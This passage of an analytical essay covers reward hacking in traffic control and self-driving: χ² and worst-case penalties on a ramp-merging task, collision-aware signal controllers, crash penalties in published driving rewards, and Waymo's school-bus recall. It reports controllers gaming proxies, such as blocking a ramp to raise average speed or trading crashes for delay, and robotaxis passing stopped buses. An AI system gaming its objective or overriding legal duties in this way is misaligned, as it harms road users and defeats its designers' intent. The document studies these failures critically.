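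Suppose the correlation is 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy that gains one standard deviation on the proxy with a χ² of 2 is guaranteed a true gain of (1 − 0.6 × 1.41)/0.8, or about 0.19. Now suppose that human drivers, the reference policy, stand still on the ramp 0.1 per cent of the time, and the new policy has cars standing there half the time. If we treat everything else as a single situation, χ² is 0.5²/0.001 + 0.5²/0.999 − 1, or about 249. The proxy gain would have to exceed about 9.5 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. If human drivers never stopped on the ramp, χ² would be infinite and the formula would guarantee no improvement, however large the proxy gain.

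Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². They recommend χ² over the more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of p/q, because χ² grows much faster as a behaviour becomes rarer among human drivers. If human drivers stood still on the ramp 0.01 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent, χ² would rise from 249 to about 2,500, but the KL divergence only from 2.8 to 3.9.

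The penalty covers both the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes in them. Pan and colleagues' detectors use a simpler method that compares only the actions at each moment, but small differences accumulate. If a human would hold a steady 10 m/s on the ramp, a car that instead brakes gently from that speed, at 0.5 m/s², stops after 20 seconds. In the insulin-dosing task, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, yet leaves the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee like the one above.

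They trained each version five times on the merging task. The table gives the median true reward for the χ² penalties, where values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
| --- | --- |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 |
| Proxy with a penalty on situations | −2.18 |
| Proxy with a penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| Proxy with a penalty on situations and actions together | −1.15 |
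| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

A controller trained on average speed alone scored about 25 times worse on the true reward than human-like driving. With the best penalty added, it scored better than human-like driving and closed 84 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

The traffic results only partly support the argument about accumulating differences. Penalising actions alone did nearly as well as the best method, and penalising situations alone barely beat the reference policy. The insulin results support the argument more strongly, since penalising actions did not improve on the reference policy in that task.

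The table also reports each method at its best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. A designer who needs a proxy because the true reward is unavailable couldn't make that choice. The theorem shows that the true reward has gone up if the right-hand side is above zero, but it doesn't show that a better policy exists.

### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the uncertainty about the true reward further. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible on whichever of these is worst for it. This sounds like an endless search, but the worst reward has an exact formula. With the proxy scaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one under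 the reference policy, the quantity to maximise is

r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

The new formula differs from Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty mainly in the subtraction inside the last square root. A policy has to change its behaviour somewhat to gain anything on the proxy, and the new formula does not penalise that necessary change.

The result is a tighter bound on the true gain, but both bounds become positive only when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²). Liu and colleagues also prove that the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². With a correlation of 0.8, a policy must therefore achieve more than 60 per cent of the largest proxy gain possible for its amount of change before either bound rules out reward hacking. With a correlation of 0.3, the value they chose for the merging task, the threshold rises to 95 per cent.

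They also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time, speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. The worst case is then a list of weights that an engineer can read. If most of the weight falls on one feature, the policy is most exposed on that feature.

On their scale, the reference policy had a true reward of −1,004 in the merging task. The main worst-case method improved this to −750 and the version with known features to −675. Laidlaw and colleagues' method did slightly better, at −666. When both methods used a correlation of 0.3, the worst-case method did better on the worst-case score, the measure it was built for, with −268 against about −51,000 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

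Even −268 is worse than the score for leaving the reference policy unchanged, which would be exactly zero because every reward function in the set averages zero under that policy. The trained policy did improve the one true reward that the researchers tested, but its worst-case score means it could do much worse than human-like driving on other rewards equally consistent with the correlation.

The method is also sensitive to the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues trained policies at nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only those at 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy on the true reward. The policy trained at 0.5 scored −1,034, and the one trained at 0.1 scored −1,428. In the method's favour, they picked 0.3 by comparing worst-case scores, without using the true reward.

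Some of the earlier method's success in traffic may have come from a penalty that was weaker than the theory calls for. Nobody can calculate χ² directly on a task with so many possible situations, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's driving from the reference policy's, and calculate the penalty from its output. In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues found that this network's error stayed at about 1.4 during training on the merging task, which is no better than guessing (2 ln 2, or 1.39). When they trained the network properly, its error fell to about 0.2. The more accurate penalty gave more protection against bad cases, because the driving policy spent less time in situations that the reference policy never reached, but the policy's true reward fell from −666 to −799.

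### Asking people which run was better

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps average speed as the proxy reward and tries to correct it by adding a term that a neural network learns in rounds. This correction starts at zero. Each round trains a policy on the current reward and pairs some of its runs with runs by a reference policy. A judge decides which run in each pair is better, and the network adjusts the correction to fit those judgements.

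Many corrections would fit a small set of judgements, so the method adds two preferences. If the original proxy already ranked a pair of runs correctly, the correction to both scores should stay near zero. If the proxy ranked them wrongly, the correction should lower the worse run's score and leave the better run's score unchanged. In the merging task, this lowers the score of the run with the blocked ramp without adding points for everything the human-like drivers did. The method suits proxies that are mostly right but reward a few situations far too highly. It relaxes both preferences over time in case the proxy has other faults.

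On the merging task, policies trained on the repaired reward beat the reference policy on the true reward, but the lead over other methods was small. After two rounds, the repair method only matched one that learns a whole reward function from scratch using judgements. Traffic was the only one of the four tasks in which the repair method never had a statistically significant lead over every alternative. It was more stable than the other methods, some of which got worse as they collected more judgements. Training a policy on the repaired reward for longer than usual eventually made the results worse in the insulin task, but not in the traffic task.

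The reference policy doesn't have to be good, because it is only a point of comparison. The method matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network. Once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is provably at least as good as the reference policy, assuming, among other things, that the judge never makes a mistake.

A program, rather than people, made the judgements in these experiments, using the true reward with some random error. The program is probably a fair substitute for a person when a ramp is blocked, since anyone comparing two complete runs would notice a queue of cars that never moves. But a person would find it much harder to notice that the cars in one run follow each other a few tenths of a second more closely.

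### What the merging task leaves out

None of these experiments counts crashes. The true objective covers commute time and smooth acceleration, and Liu and colleagues add the distance between vehicles, weighted a tenth as much as the other terms. The simulated human drivers slow down whenever they get too close to the car in front, which real drivers sometimes fail to do. Cars parked on a ramp might cause rear-end crashes or prevent collisions at the merge, and the results don't show which.

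The experiments show average speed failing as a proxy because no limit stopped the controller from blocking the ramp, but they do not show the controller using up a safety margin against crashes. A maximum waiting time on the ramp would have prevented this particular failure. Laidlaw and colleagues object to relying on such constraints because designers would have to foresee every one they need, and a maximum waiting time is easier to think of after seeing the blocked ramp.

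It is also unclear how well the remedies would protect a crash margin. Penalties based on χ² are large when a policy does something rare, but small changes to common behavior can also shrink a margin. Suppose human drivers keep an average time gap of 1.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, and a controller shifts the whole distribution down by 0.2 seconds. If the gaps follow a bell curve, χ² is e^0.25 − 1, or 0.28, compared with 249 for the blocked ramp in the earlier example. At 25 m/s, the shift raises the flow from 2,118 vehicles an hour to 2,400. The penalty is small because many human drivers already follow at 1.3 seconds, regardless of how the shift affects the crash rate.

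The guarantees are also of little use if the reference policy is unsafe, because they only ensure that the new policy will be no worse. Human-like driving is a convenient reference for cars because researchers have good models of it. For a new kind of controller with no record of acceptable operation, somebody would first have to build and check a reference policy. The repair method can start from a poor one, but the quality of the result then depends much more on the judge.

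Both penalty methods need the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, either as a number or indirectly through the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it from a sample of situations in which the true reward is known. If 100 independent situations gave a correlation of 0.3, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 0.11 to 0.47. Their method did worse than the reference policy at some values in that range. Narrowing the interval to between 0.25 and 0.35 would take about 1,300 independent situations, and more if the situations came from the same few runs.

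A sample of 1,300 moments is easy to collect when the true reward is commute time. If the true objective includes crashes, the sample has to include them too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at one fatal crash per million hours. At that rate, 1,300 moments of ordinary driving would almost certainly include no fatal crashes, and the estimate would only measure how well average speed tracks the rest of the objective.

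## Traffic signals trained to reduce delay

The cars in the merging task could choose any acceleration and could even stop permanently. A learning traffic signal usually has far fewer options because its designers fix the settings that keep conflicting streams of traffic apart. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, describes such a controller for a busy four-way junction in Kuwait.

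### What the controller may change

The signal runs through four greens in a fixed order. East–west traffic goes straight or turns right, then turns left, and north–south traffic follows in the same way. At the start of each green, the controller observes how many cars have stopped in every lane and how long they have waited. It sets the green's length, from 15 to 60 seconds. A 3-second yellow follows every green, and the controller cannot change it. A real signal cabinet also contains a conflict monitor, a separate device that intervenes if conflicting greens light together.

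The reward for each green is

r = 0.3 × (cars let through) − 0.3 × (cars queuing) − 0.3 × (waiting time)/10

with the queue and the waiting time divided by the number of lanes. Alsaqabi trained the controller in SUMO, the simulator behind the merging task, on 24-hour days built from real traffic counts. It cut the average delay to 27 seconds per car. A fixed timetable gave 51 seconds, and an actuated controller, which lengthens a green when the queue is longer, gave 42.

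All three controllers let through about 36,225 cars a day, because each eventually served everyone who arrived. Throughput is therefore almost useless for judging which controller is better, and it was also a poor reward on its own. When Alsaqabi removed the queue and waiting terms from the reward, the average delay rose to 77 seconds, compared with 49 for the fixed timetable under the same mix of demand. One possible reason is that the reward counts cars per green, so a long green scores better than a short one even when cars are waiting on the cross street.

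The fixed order and the 60-second maximum prevent one of the failures described earlier, in which the controller holds three cars on a side street indefinitely. No movement can wait more than about 190 seconds for its next green.

The 15-second minimum green protects pedestrians less well. In quiet hours the controller kept its greens close to that minimum, which works in the simulation because all the traffic is passenger cars. The east–west road has eight lanes, and if each is 12 feet wide, a pedestrian walking at the manual's speed needs 27 seconds to cross, on top of the walk signal. Unless there is a refuge halfway, the real junction would need a much longer minimum whenever someone wants to cross.

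### What a second of clearance time is worth

Suppose a signal has a 90-second cycle with four clearance times of 6 seconds each. That leaves 66 seconds of green. Cutting each clearance time by one second adds 4 seconds of green, or 6 per cent. If each green serves one lane and a car leaves every two seconds, the junction can handle 80 more cars an hour.

Shortening the clearance times can reduce delay much more when the junction is nearly full. In the simplest queueing model, a junction that uses a share x of its capacity has an average queue of x/(1 − x) cars. If traffic needs 64 of the 66 seconds of green, the average queue is 32 cars. With 70 seconds available, it is about 11. Real signals don't follow this model exactly, but their queues also grow steeply near capacity. A reward like Alsaqabi's would favor shortening the clearance times if the controller could change them, because it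 includes no penalty for doing so.

The standard formula for the yellow shows what those seconds are for:

yellow = t + v/(2a + 64.4g)

Here t is the driver's reaction time in seconds, v the speed in feet per second, a the deceleration in feet per second squared, and g the slope of the road, which is negative downhill. For the earlier example of a car at 45 mph on a flat road, the formula gives 1 + 66/20, or 4.3 seconds. On a 3 per cent downhill slope, it gives about 4.7 seconds.

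The all-red interval gives a car that entered at the last moment time to clear the junction. If the junction is 80 feet wide and the car is 20 feet long, the car must travel 100 feet, which takes 1.5 seconds at 66 feet per second. The yellow and all-red intervals together come to 5.8 seconds, so a 6-second clearance time at this speed leaves only 0.2 seconds to spare.

Suppose someone cuts the yellow from 4.3 seconds to 3.3. Any driver between 218 and 284 feet away when the light turns yellow can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before red. At 600 cars an hour in a lane, a car will be in that stretch at about one in six changes to yellow. With 40 cycles an hour, six or seven drivers per lane will enter on red each hour, up to a second late. The latest of them will still be crossing during the first second of the other street's green. Drivers starting from a stop will usually be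 slow enough to miss them, but a driver who arrives at full speed just as the light turns green may hit one.

An engineer can shorten the yellow and still follow the formula by changing its assumptions. Assuming a deceleration of 12 feet per second squared instead of 10 cuts the yellow at 45 mph by about half a second, to 3.75 seconds. Under the original assumptions, the 3-second yellow in the Kuwaiti simulation is long enough only for speeds up to about 27 mph.

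The formula for yellow-light duration also assumed that a driver who cannot stop will continue at full speed. Mats Järlström pointed this out after a red-light camera in Beaverton, Oregon, caught his wife in 2013. Drivers slow down to turn, and one who brakes from 45 mph to 20 mph before reaching the line can need as much as 6.1 seconds of yellow. The Institute of Transportation Engineers, whose guidance many American agencies follow, added an allowance for turning drivers in 2020.

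### Why training seldom shows a crash

In most simulators, short clearance times would not cause crashes that could teach a controller to avoid them. According to SUMO's documentation, its default driver model lets each car go as fast as it can while still being able to stop if the car ahead brakes. Simulated drivers with a green light also wait for any car still in the junction. If designers let a controller cut the clearance time to zero, these drivers would wait for the junction to clear, and the results would show a little extra delay.

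Alsaqabi acknowledges that the Kuwaiti model assumes full compliance with the signals, so it leaves out red-light running. This simplification is reasonable for comparing three controllers with the same yellow, but it excludes the behaviour that the yellow is meant to manage. The low delay is therefore not evidence for or against safety.

Researchers who want collisions in a traffic simulation have to create the conditions for them. In *SafeLight*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) raised the probability that a simulated driver ignores vehicles already in the junction. In *CFLight*, first released in December 2025, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) set that probability to 40 per cent and switched on collision checks inside junctions, which SUMO leaves off by default.

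Under these settings, the number of collisions cannot predict how often people would crash on a real street. It is still useful for comparing controllers, because each is tested with the same careless drivers. But the comparison mainly covers conflicts between crossing cars, so a controller that does well may still encourage rear-end crashes.

Even when the simulation includes collisions, training a controller to reduce delay does little to make it prevent them. In Li and colleagues' setup, cars that collide stop for one second before the simulator moves them on, whereas a real crash can close a lane for an hour.

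### Adding collisions to the objective

Both groups concentrated on left turns in countries that drive on the right. A permitted left turn lets drivers cross through gaps in oncoming traffic. A protected left turn stops the oncoming traffic first, which is safer but takes green time from other cars.

SafeLight adds rules from a federal signal timing manual to a controller trained to cut waiting time. One rule treats a permitted left turn as unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic is above 45 mph. Du and colleagues tried several ways of using the rules. SafeLight-Act overrides the controller and turns the left-turn signal red when a rule is broken. SafeLight-R leaves the choice to the controller but changes its reward according to how far its preferences differ from those set by the rules. SafeLight-Loss adds a similar penalty directly to the loss function used to update the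 controller's neural network.

After each collision, CFLight uses a neural network trained on earlier traffic to predict what would have happened if the signal had switched to a different phase just before the crash. The controller learns from these predicted outcomes as well as the real ones. CFLight-R includes the comparison between predicted and real outcomes in the reward, and CFLight-Loss includes it in the network's update.

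| Test | Controller | Average delay (s) | Collisions per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Du and colleagues, artificial junction | Trained on delay only | 10.7 | 24.5 |
| | Fixed timetable | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| | SafeLight-Loss | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| | SafeLight-R | 16.6 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues, artificial junction | Trained on delay only | 4.2 | 19.0 |
| | Fixed timetable | 31.2 | 7.6 |
| | CFLight-R | 8.7 | 2.5 |
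| | CFLight-Loss | 29.9 | 1.3 |
| Li and colleagues, junction in Cologne | Trained on delay only | 5.5 | 40.1 |
| | Fixed timetable | 67.3 | 35.1 |
| | CFLight-R | 20.3 | 5.3 |

Of the controllers in the table, the one trained only on delay had the shortest delay and the most collisions in every test, even more than the fixed timetable. The gap in collisions is wide at the artificial junctions and narrower at the single Cologne junction, at about 5 collisions in 40, but Li and colleagues found the same ranking on networks of three and eight Cologne junctions. Freedom to choose the order of greens may be part of the cause. Du and colleagues report that controllers that can pick any phase next generally had more collisions than those that kept to a fixed cycle, and they give this as one reason most real signals use a fixed cycle.

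The first reductions in collisions added little delay. SafeLight-Loss removed 84 per cent of collisions and added 2.4 seconds of delay per car. SafeLight-R removed the rest and added another 3.5 seconds. CFLight-R roughly doubled the delay on the artificial junction, an increase of about 4 seconds, and throughput did not fall. In Cologne the same method added nearly 15 seconds, enough for a city to notice, although the delay was still 70 per cent lower than with the fixed timetable.

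Preventing the last few collisions slowed traffic far more. CFLight-Loss produced Li and colleagues' headline result of 93.1 per cent fewer collisions than the delay-only controller, but it had about seven times the delay and let through 38 per cent fewer cars. Compared with CFLight-R, it avoided about one more collision per run and added 21 seconds of delay to every trip. Li and colleagues say the 93.1 per cent reduction came with better traffic efficiency, but the delay-only controller did better on both delay and throughput.

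A Cologne controller trained on collisions alone, with no reward for moving traffic, still had 4.4 collisions per run. Given the variation between runs, that is no clear improvement on CFLight-R's 5.3. Average delay rose to almost 12 minutes, and throughput fell by more than a quarter. Safety alone is as incomplete an objective as delay, since a controller can meet much of it by keeping people waiting at red lights.

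SafeLight-Act overrode the controller but still had 0.2 collisions per run on the artificial junction. Du and colleagues replayed such crashes and found that they involved a yellow phase. In one, a car entered on yellow and was still in the junction when the light turned red, and an opposing car hit it. The rules covered left turns but not clearance time, which Du and colleagues leave to future work.

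### Pricing near misses in Melbourne

A controller needs some exchange rate between seconds and injuries. In SafeLight and CFLight, the researchers choose it by setting weights. Chan, Nassir and colleagues (2025), in *Preemptive crash risk reduction through a real-time cost-based safety prediction model*, derive it from money. They simulated a junction in Carlton, Melbourne, 60 times for each traffic scenario and counted near misses, then gave each one a price:

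cost = (chance of a crash) × (chance of severe injury) × (value of avoiding that injury)

The model calculates the chance of a crash as e^(−TTC/0.5), where TTC, the time to collision, is the number of seconds until two cars would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. At one second, the chance is 13.5 per cent. The chance of severe injury depends on the angle of impact and the change in speed. The model's dollar values are based on what people in New South Wales are willing to pay to avoid a crash. For a 50 per cent chance of severe injury, the model uses a value of A$85,296, and a near miss at one second costs about A$5,800.

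A city can usefully compare this figure with the value of drivers' time, but the values rise in steps. When the chance of severe injury rises from 69 to 70 per cent, the value jumps to A$507,553 and the cost of a near miss rises from about A$8,000 to A$48,000. An optimiser could greatly reduce the calculated cost by keeping near misses just below a step, while making them hardly any safer.

The simulations are also too slow to run while a signal is operating, so Chan and colleagues trained a faster model to predict the cost. It accounts for 52 to 69 per cent of the variation, depending on the order of phases. An optimiser that searches for the setting with the lowest predicted cost will tend to find some whose cost the model has underestimated, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

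Chan and colleagues found that risk rose with the length of the green and fell with the time cars had spent waiting, because many near misses happen as cars follow one another through stop-and-go traffic. Keeping vehicles stationary would reduce the risk, as it did in Cologne, but increase delay. Longer protected right turns, which cross oncoming traffic in Australia, also reduced risky conflicts, but too much protected time wasted green and added congestion. The model's recommended settings were short greens with permitted turns when turning traffic was light, and more protection as turning traffic grew.

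A long wait can lead pedestrians to cross on red. *Regulating jaywalking behaviour in adaptive traffic signal control* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians who tolerate only a certain wait and then cross on red if they see a large enough gap in traffic. The controller sets the phases and their lengths, and its reward accounts for both delay and the risk from jaywalking. In four demand scenarios at a simulated Melbourne junction, it reduced pedestrian delay and jaywalking compared with actuated control. The two goals support each other here, since a pedestrian who gets a green sooner has less reason to cross on red. If the simulated pedestrians always obeyed the signal, the controller's reward would not reflect this benefit.

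In the remaining Melbourne study, *Multi-Objective Multi-Step Adaptive Traffic Control (MOMSATC)*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predict the risk and delay of each possible signal plan and choose among the plans by a stated order of priority, so an agency can put pedestrians first. In their case study, risk fell significantly for both pedestrians and drivers, with "moderate trade-offs in delay".

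They also review field studies in which cities gave up green time for safety. One found that pedestrian crash risk was 42 per cent lower where pedestrians got a head start over turning cars. In California and Alberta, stopping all cars while people crossed reduced conflicts, but more pedestrians crossed against the signal. A controller that accepts more delay for safety can therefore lose part of the benefit if people respond by ignoring the signal.

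### A safety score made of queues

In the studies so far, safety means collisions, near misses or people crossing on red. Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, published in February, use the word differently. Their "traffic safety constraints" for a simulated network of 16 junctions are

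- an average queue of no more than 50 vehicles per junction
- an expected longest wait of no more than 120 seconds
- average throughput of at least 80 per cent of a baseline.

Chandra and colleagues' controller completed 95.2 per cent of its runs without breaking a constraint, which they report as its safety rate. A standard learning controller managed 69 per cent and a fixed timetable 58 per cent. They also prove a bound on how far the system will exceed the constraints in the long run, provided its traffic model's errors stay below a certain threshold. The proof concerns congestion, so it would hold even if the controller caused crashes, provided the queues stayed short.

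This definition can rank controllers in the opposite order to a crash count. Chandra and colleagues' fixed timetable is the least safe option, whereas in the SafeLight experiments a fixed timetable had less than a third as many collisions as a learning controller trained on delay. The networks differ, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they show that one measure is a poor guide to the other. Shortening every yellow by a second would probably raise the safety rate, because it would help meet all three constraints.

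This is partly a matter of vocabulary, since researchers in reinforcement learning often call any limit on a controller's behaviour a safety constraint. Chandra and colleagues state theirs openly. Their limit on waiting also has some safety value, because long waits tempt people to go through a red light, and the side street in the earlier example had no such limit. But delay and throughput already make up most of the reward, so using them again as safety constraints measures nearly the same thing twice. An agency that reads "95.2 per cent safe" may believe that somebody has tested for crashes.

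### Yellow times and adaptive signals on real streets

People set the length of the yellow at most real signals. Adaptive systems generally change the greens and keep the clearance times engineers entered, and Wisconsin bans varying the yellow from cycle to cycle. Field evidence on short yellows is therefore evidence about decisions made by people, not by optimisers.

The best evidence on clearance times comes from an experiment that lengthened them. Retting, Chapline and Williams (2002), in *Changes in crash risk following re-timing of traffic signal change intervals*, randomly assigned junctions either to keep their clearance times or to adopt the engineers' recommended values. Of the 51 junctions eligible for retiming, 40 needed a change. Over the next three years they had 12 per cent fewer injury crashes than the comparison group, and 37 per cent fewer crashes involving pedestrians or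 cyclists. No algorithm had caused the original timings at those 40 junctions to depart from the recommended values, and the experiment does not show whether the cause was pressure to reduce delay or old assumptions that nobody had revisited.

Red-light cameras add a financial motive, because short yellows produce fines. In 2014 Chicago's inspector general reported that the city had begun issuing camera tickets after yellows of 2.9 seconds, when it had previously required 3.0. The change accounted for about 77,000 tickets, worth $7.7 million. The case is only weak evidence about throughput, because the city relaxed an enforcement limit and the measure at stake was revenue, but it shows that a change too small for a driver to notice can have large effects.

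In Philadelphia, Retting, Ferguson and Farmer (2008) separated the effects of timing and enforcement. Lengthening the yellow by about a second cut red-light running by 36 per cent, and adding cameras then cut the remaining violations by 96 per cent. The longer yellow helped drivers who could not have stopped in time, and the cameras mostly deterred drivers who could have stopped.

The evidence on automated decisions concerns adaptive signals that follow rules written by engineers. The South Carolina estimate mentioned earlier came from a prediction model, but Fink, Kwigizile and Oh (2016) used crash records from 498 junctions in Michigan, some of them controlled by the adaptive system SCATS. They estimated that SCATS reduced angle crashes, in which one car hits the side of another, by up to 19.3 per cent. Minor injuries became more common, and the study found no significant fall in deaths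 or incapacitating injuries.

Those figures suggest that adapting green times does not make junctions more dangerous overall, at least where clearance times are fixed. However, they come from comparing different junctions, so some of the effect may reflect where Michigan installed the system. SCATS also has much less freedom than a controller that can choose any phase next, the type that had the most collisions in simulation.

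## Robotaxis: making progress against giving way

A driverless car must decide many times a minute whether to go or wait, for instance when it meets a gap in oncoming traffic, a pedestrian near the kerb or a stopped bus. Going gets the passengers there sooner, and waiting usually leaves more room for error. An objective that rewards progress and penalises crashes determines how much extra crash risk is acceptable for each minute saved, even if its designers never worked out the figure.

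### The crash rate a reward accepts

Suppose a learning car earns 1 point for every kilometre it drives and loses 1,000 points for every crash. If it crashes once every d kilometres on average, its score per kilometre is

1 − 1,000/d

Under the objective, a parked car scores zero, so driving scores higher whenever the car crashes less than once per 1,000 km. A typical American drives that far in less than a month.

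The distance needed to offset a crash doesn't depend on trip length. A successful 10 km trip scores 10, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 5 − 1,000, or −995. Offsetting that crash takes 99.5 successful trips, which add up to 1,000 km when combined with the 5 km driven before the crash.

At the break-even crash rate, a car scores the same as if it had stayed parked. A well-trained car may crash far less often, because every crash loses it points. But the same exchange rate between distance and crashes also determines which of two driving styles scores higher. Suppose a cautious car covers 20 km in an hour and crashes once every 100,000 km, which gives it 19.8 points an hour. A pushier car that gives way less often covers 22 km in an hour. It scores higher as long as it crashes less than once every 10,000 km, so a car can raise its score by driving 10 per cent farther even if it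 crashes almost ten times as often per kilometre.

Waiting for a school bus is penalized even more. A car that would otherwise travel at 20 km/h loses a third of a point by waiting for one minute. With this objective, it would drive past the bus whenever it estimated the chance of hitting someone at less than 1 in 3,000. The law requires the car to wait however low the estimated risk, so a designer who wants it to obey has to add a much larger penalty or a fixed rule.

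### Published driving rewards

In a 2021 survey of 19 papers, Knox and colleagues studied 10 in detail and could calculate the break-even rate for the reward functions in nine. Seven of those nine reward functions gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that never left its parking space.

The other two passed that test, but none of the nine required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. To get that estimate, they multiplied the police-reported crash rate for American drivers of that age by 37 to account for alcohol. By their calculation, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable under even the strictest reward.

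The comparison is rough because police never hear about many minor collisions, while a simulator can count every one, and because one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. These problems might account for a factor of ten, but hardly for a factor of 2,000.

Designers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low. A car that has barely begun to learn crashes constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is too high, the best policy it can find is to stay parked. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty in stages until it reaches its proper value. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a human rate of one fatal crash in 30 million miles. At that rate, the proper penalty for a fatal crash in the example above would be at least 48 million points.

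The low penalties may also result from how researchers chose their rewards. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably in their tests. A penalty chosen that way reflects what made training work, which may have little to do with how many crashes people would accept on a road.

These were research projects, mostly in simulators, so the survey doesn't show what companies use in cars on public roads. A 2024 review of driving rewards by Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner still found poorly formulated objectives that took little account of the driving context. Knox and colleagues had suggested stating the reward in money, so that people could check how it weighs each outcome against the others. The Melbourne model of near misses does this for a junction.

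### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. For years its cars had a reputation for waiting too long. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how that changed in San Francisco, where people saw the cars change lanes in a tunnel and pull away while a pedestrian was still in the crosswalk. In nearby San Bruno, one made an illegal U-turn in front of the police.

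Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which he said was necessary to expand in such a busy city. His other reason was that cars that are too passive disrupt everyone else. Traffic rules can also conflict. A driver stuck behind a parked delivery truck must either cross a double yellow line or block the road, and Waymo's cars now cross the line.

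Waymo wanted its cars to make more progress, but Ludwick gave no date for the change and was not talking about school buses.

### The investigation and the recall

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), notes that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and calls the likelihood of earlier incidents "high".

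On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Its explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August, Waymo released a new version that used a different method to predict what other road users would do. With this method, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path.

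If that account is complete, the cars broke the law because of a feature meant to make them give way, which served the bus's progress rather than their own. The feature was not new and the legal duty to stay put had not changed, but a new prediction method made the two conflict, and the software apparently had no fixed rule that put the duty first. The case comes closest to the third form of drift, in which behaviour changes in a way that no limit in the software covers, because nobody had relaxed a limit or pushed a parameter up to one.

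Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. After the update, avoiding an obstruction was no longer supposed to take priority over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo counted 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The August release may not explain every case, because some may have happened before it. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May.

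### Violations after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by 20 November, or about 1.5 a week. It said five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. The installation took until 17 November, so some of those five violations may have involved cars that still had the old software.

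Later cases are harder to explain that way. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that cameras on Austin's buses recorded one on 19 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January. That is five more in about five school weeks, leaving out the holidays. At the old rate, we would expect seven or eight. Even then, chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time, so Austin's count cannot show whether the fix helped.

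The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Those hours cover both rush hours, so people at Waymo had to choose between service and caution. Waymo said its cars were already better than human drivers around school buses. If it was right, a pause would have sent some passengers to drivers who passed buses more often.

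The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which recommends changes but does not regulate, investigated an incident on 12 January 2026. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different failure from the one in the recall. An empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street in Austin met a school bus that was loading students from the opposite side of the road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

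This time a person gave the wrong answer, and the software acted on it. Changing the software's priorities would not have prevented that mistake, but a rule requiring the car to stay stopped while its own sensors detect a stop arm might have kept it from passing the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was stopped, and no vehicle hit anyone.

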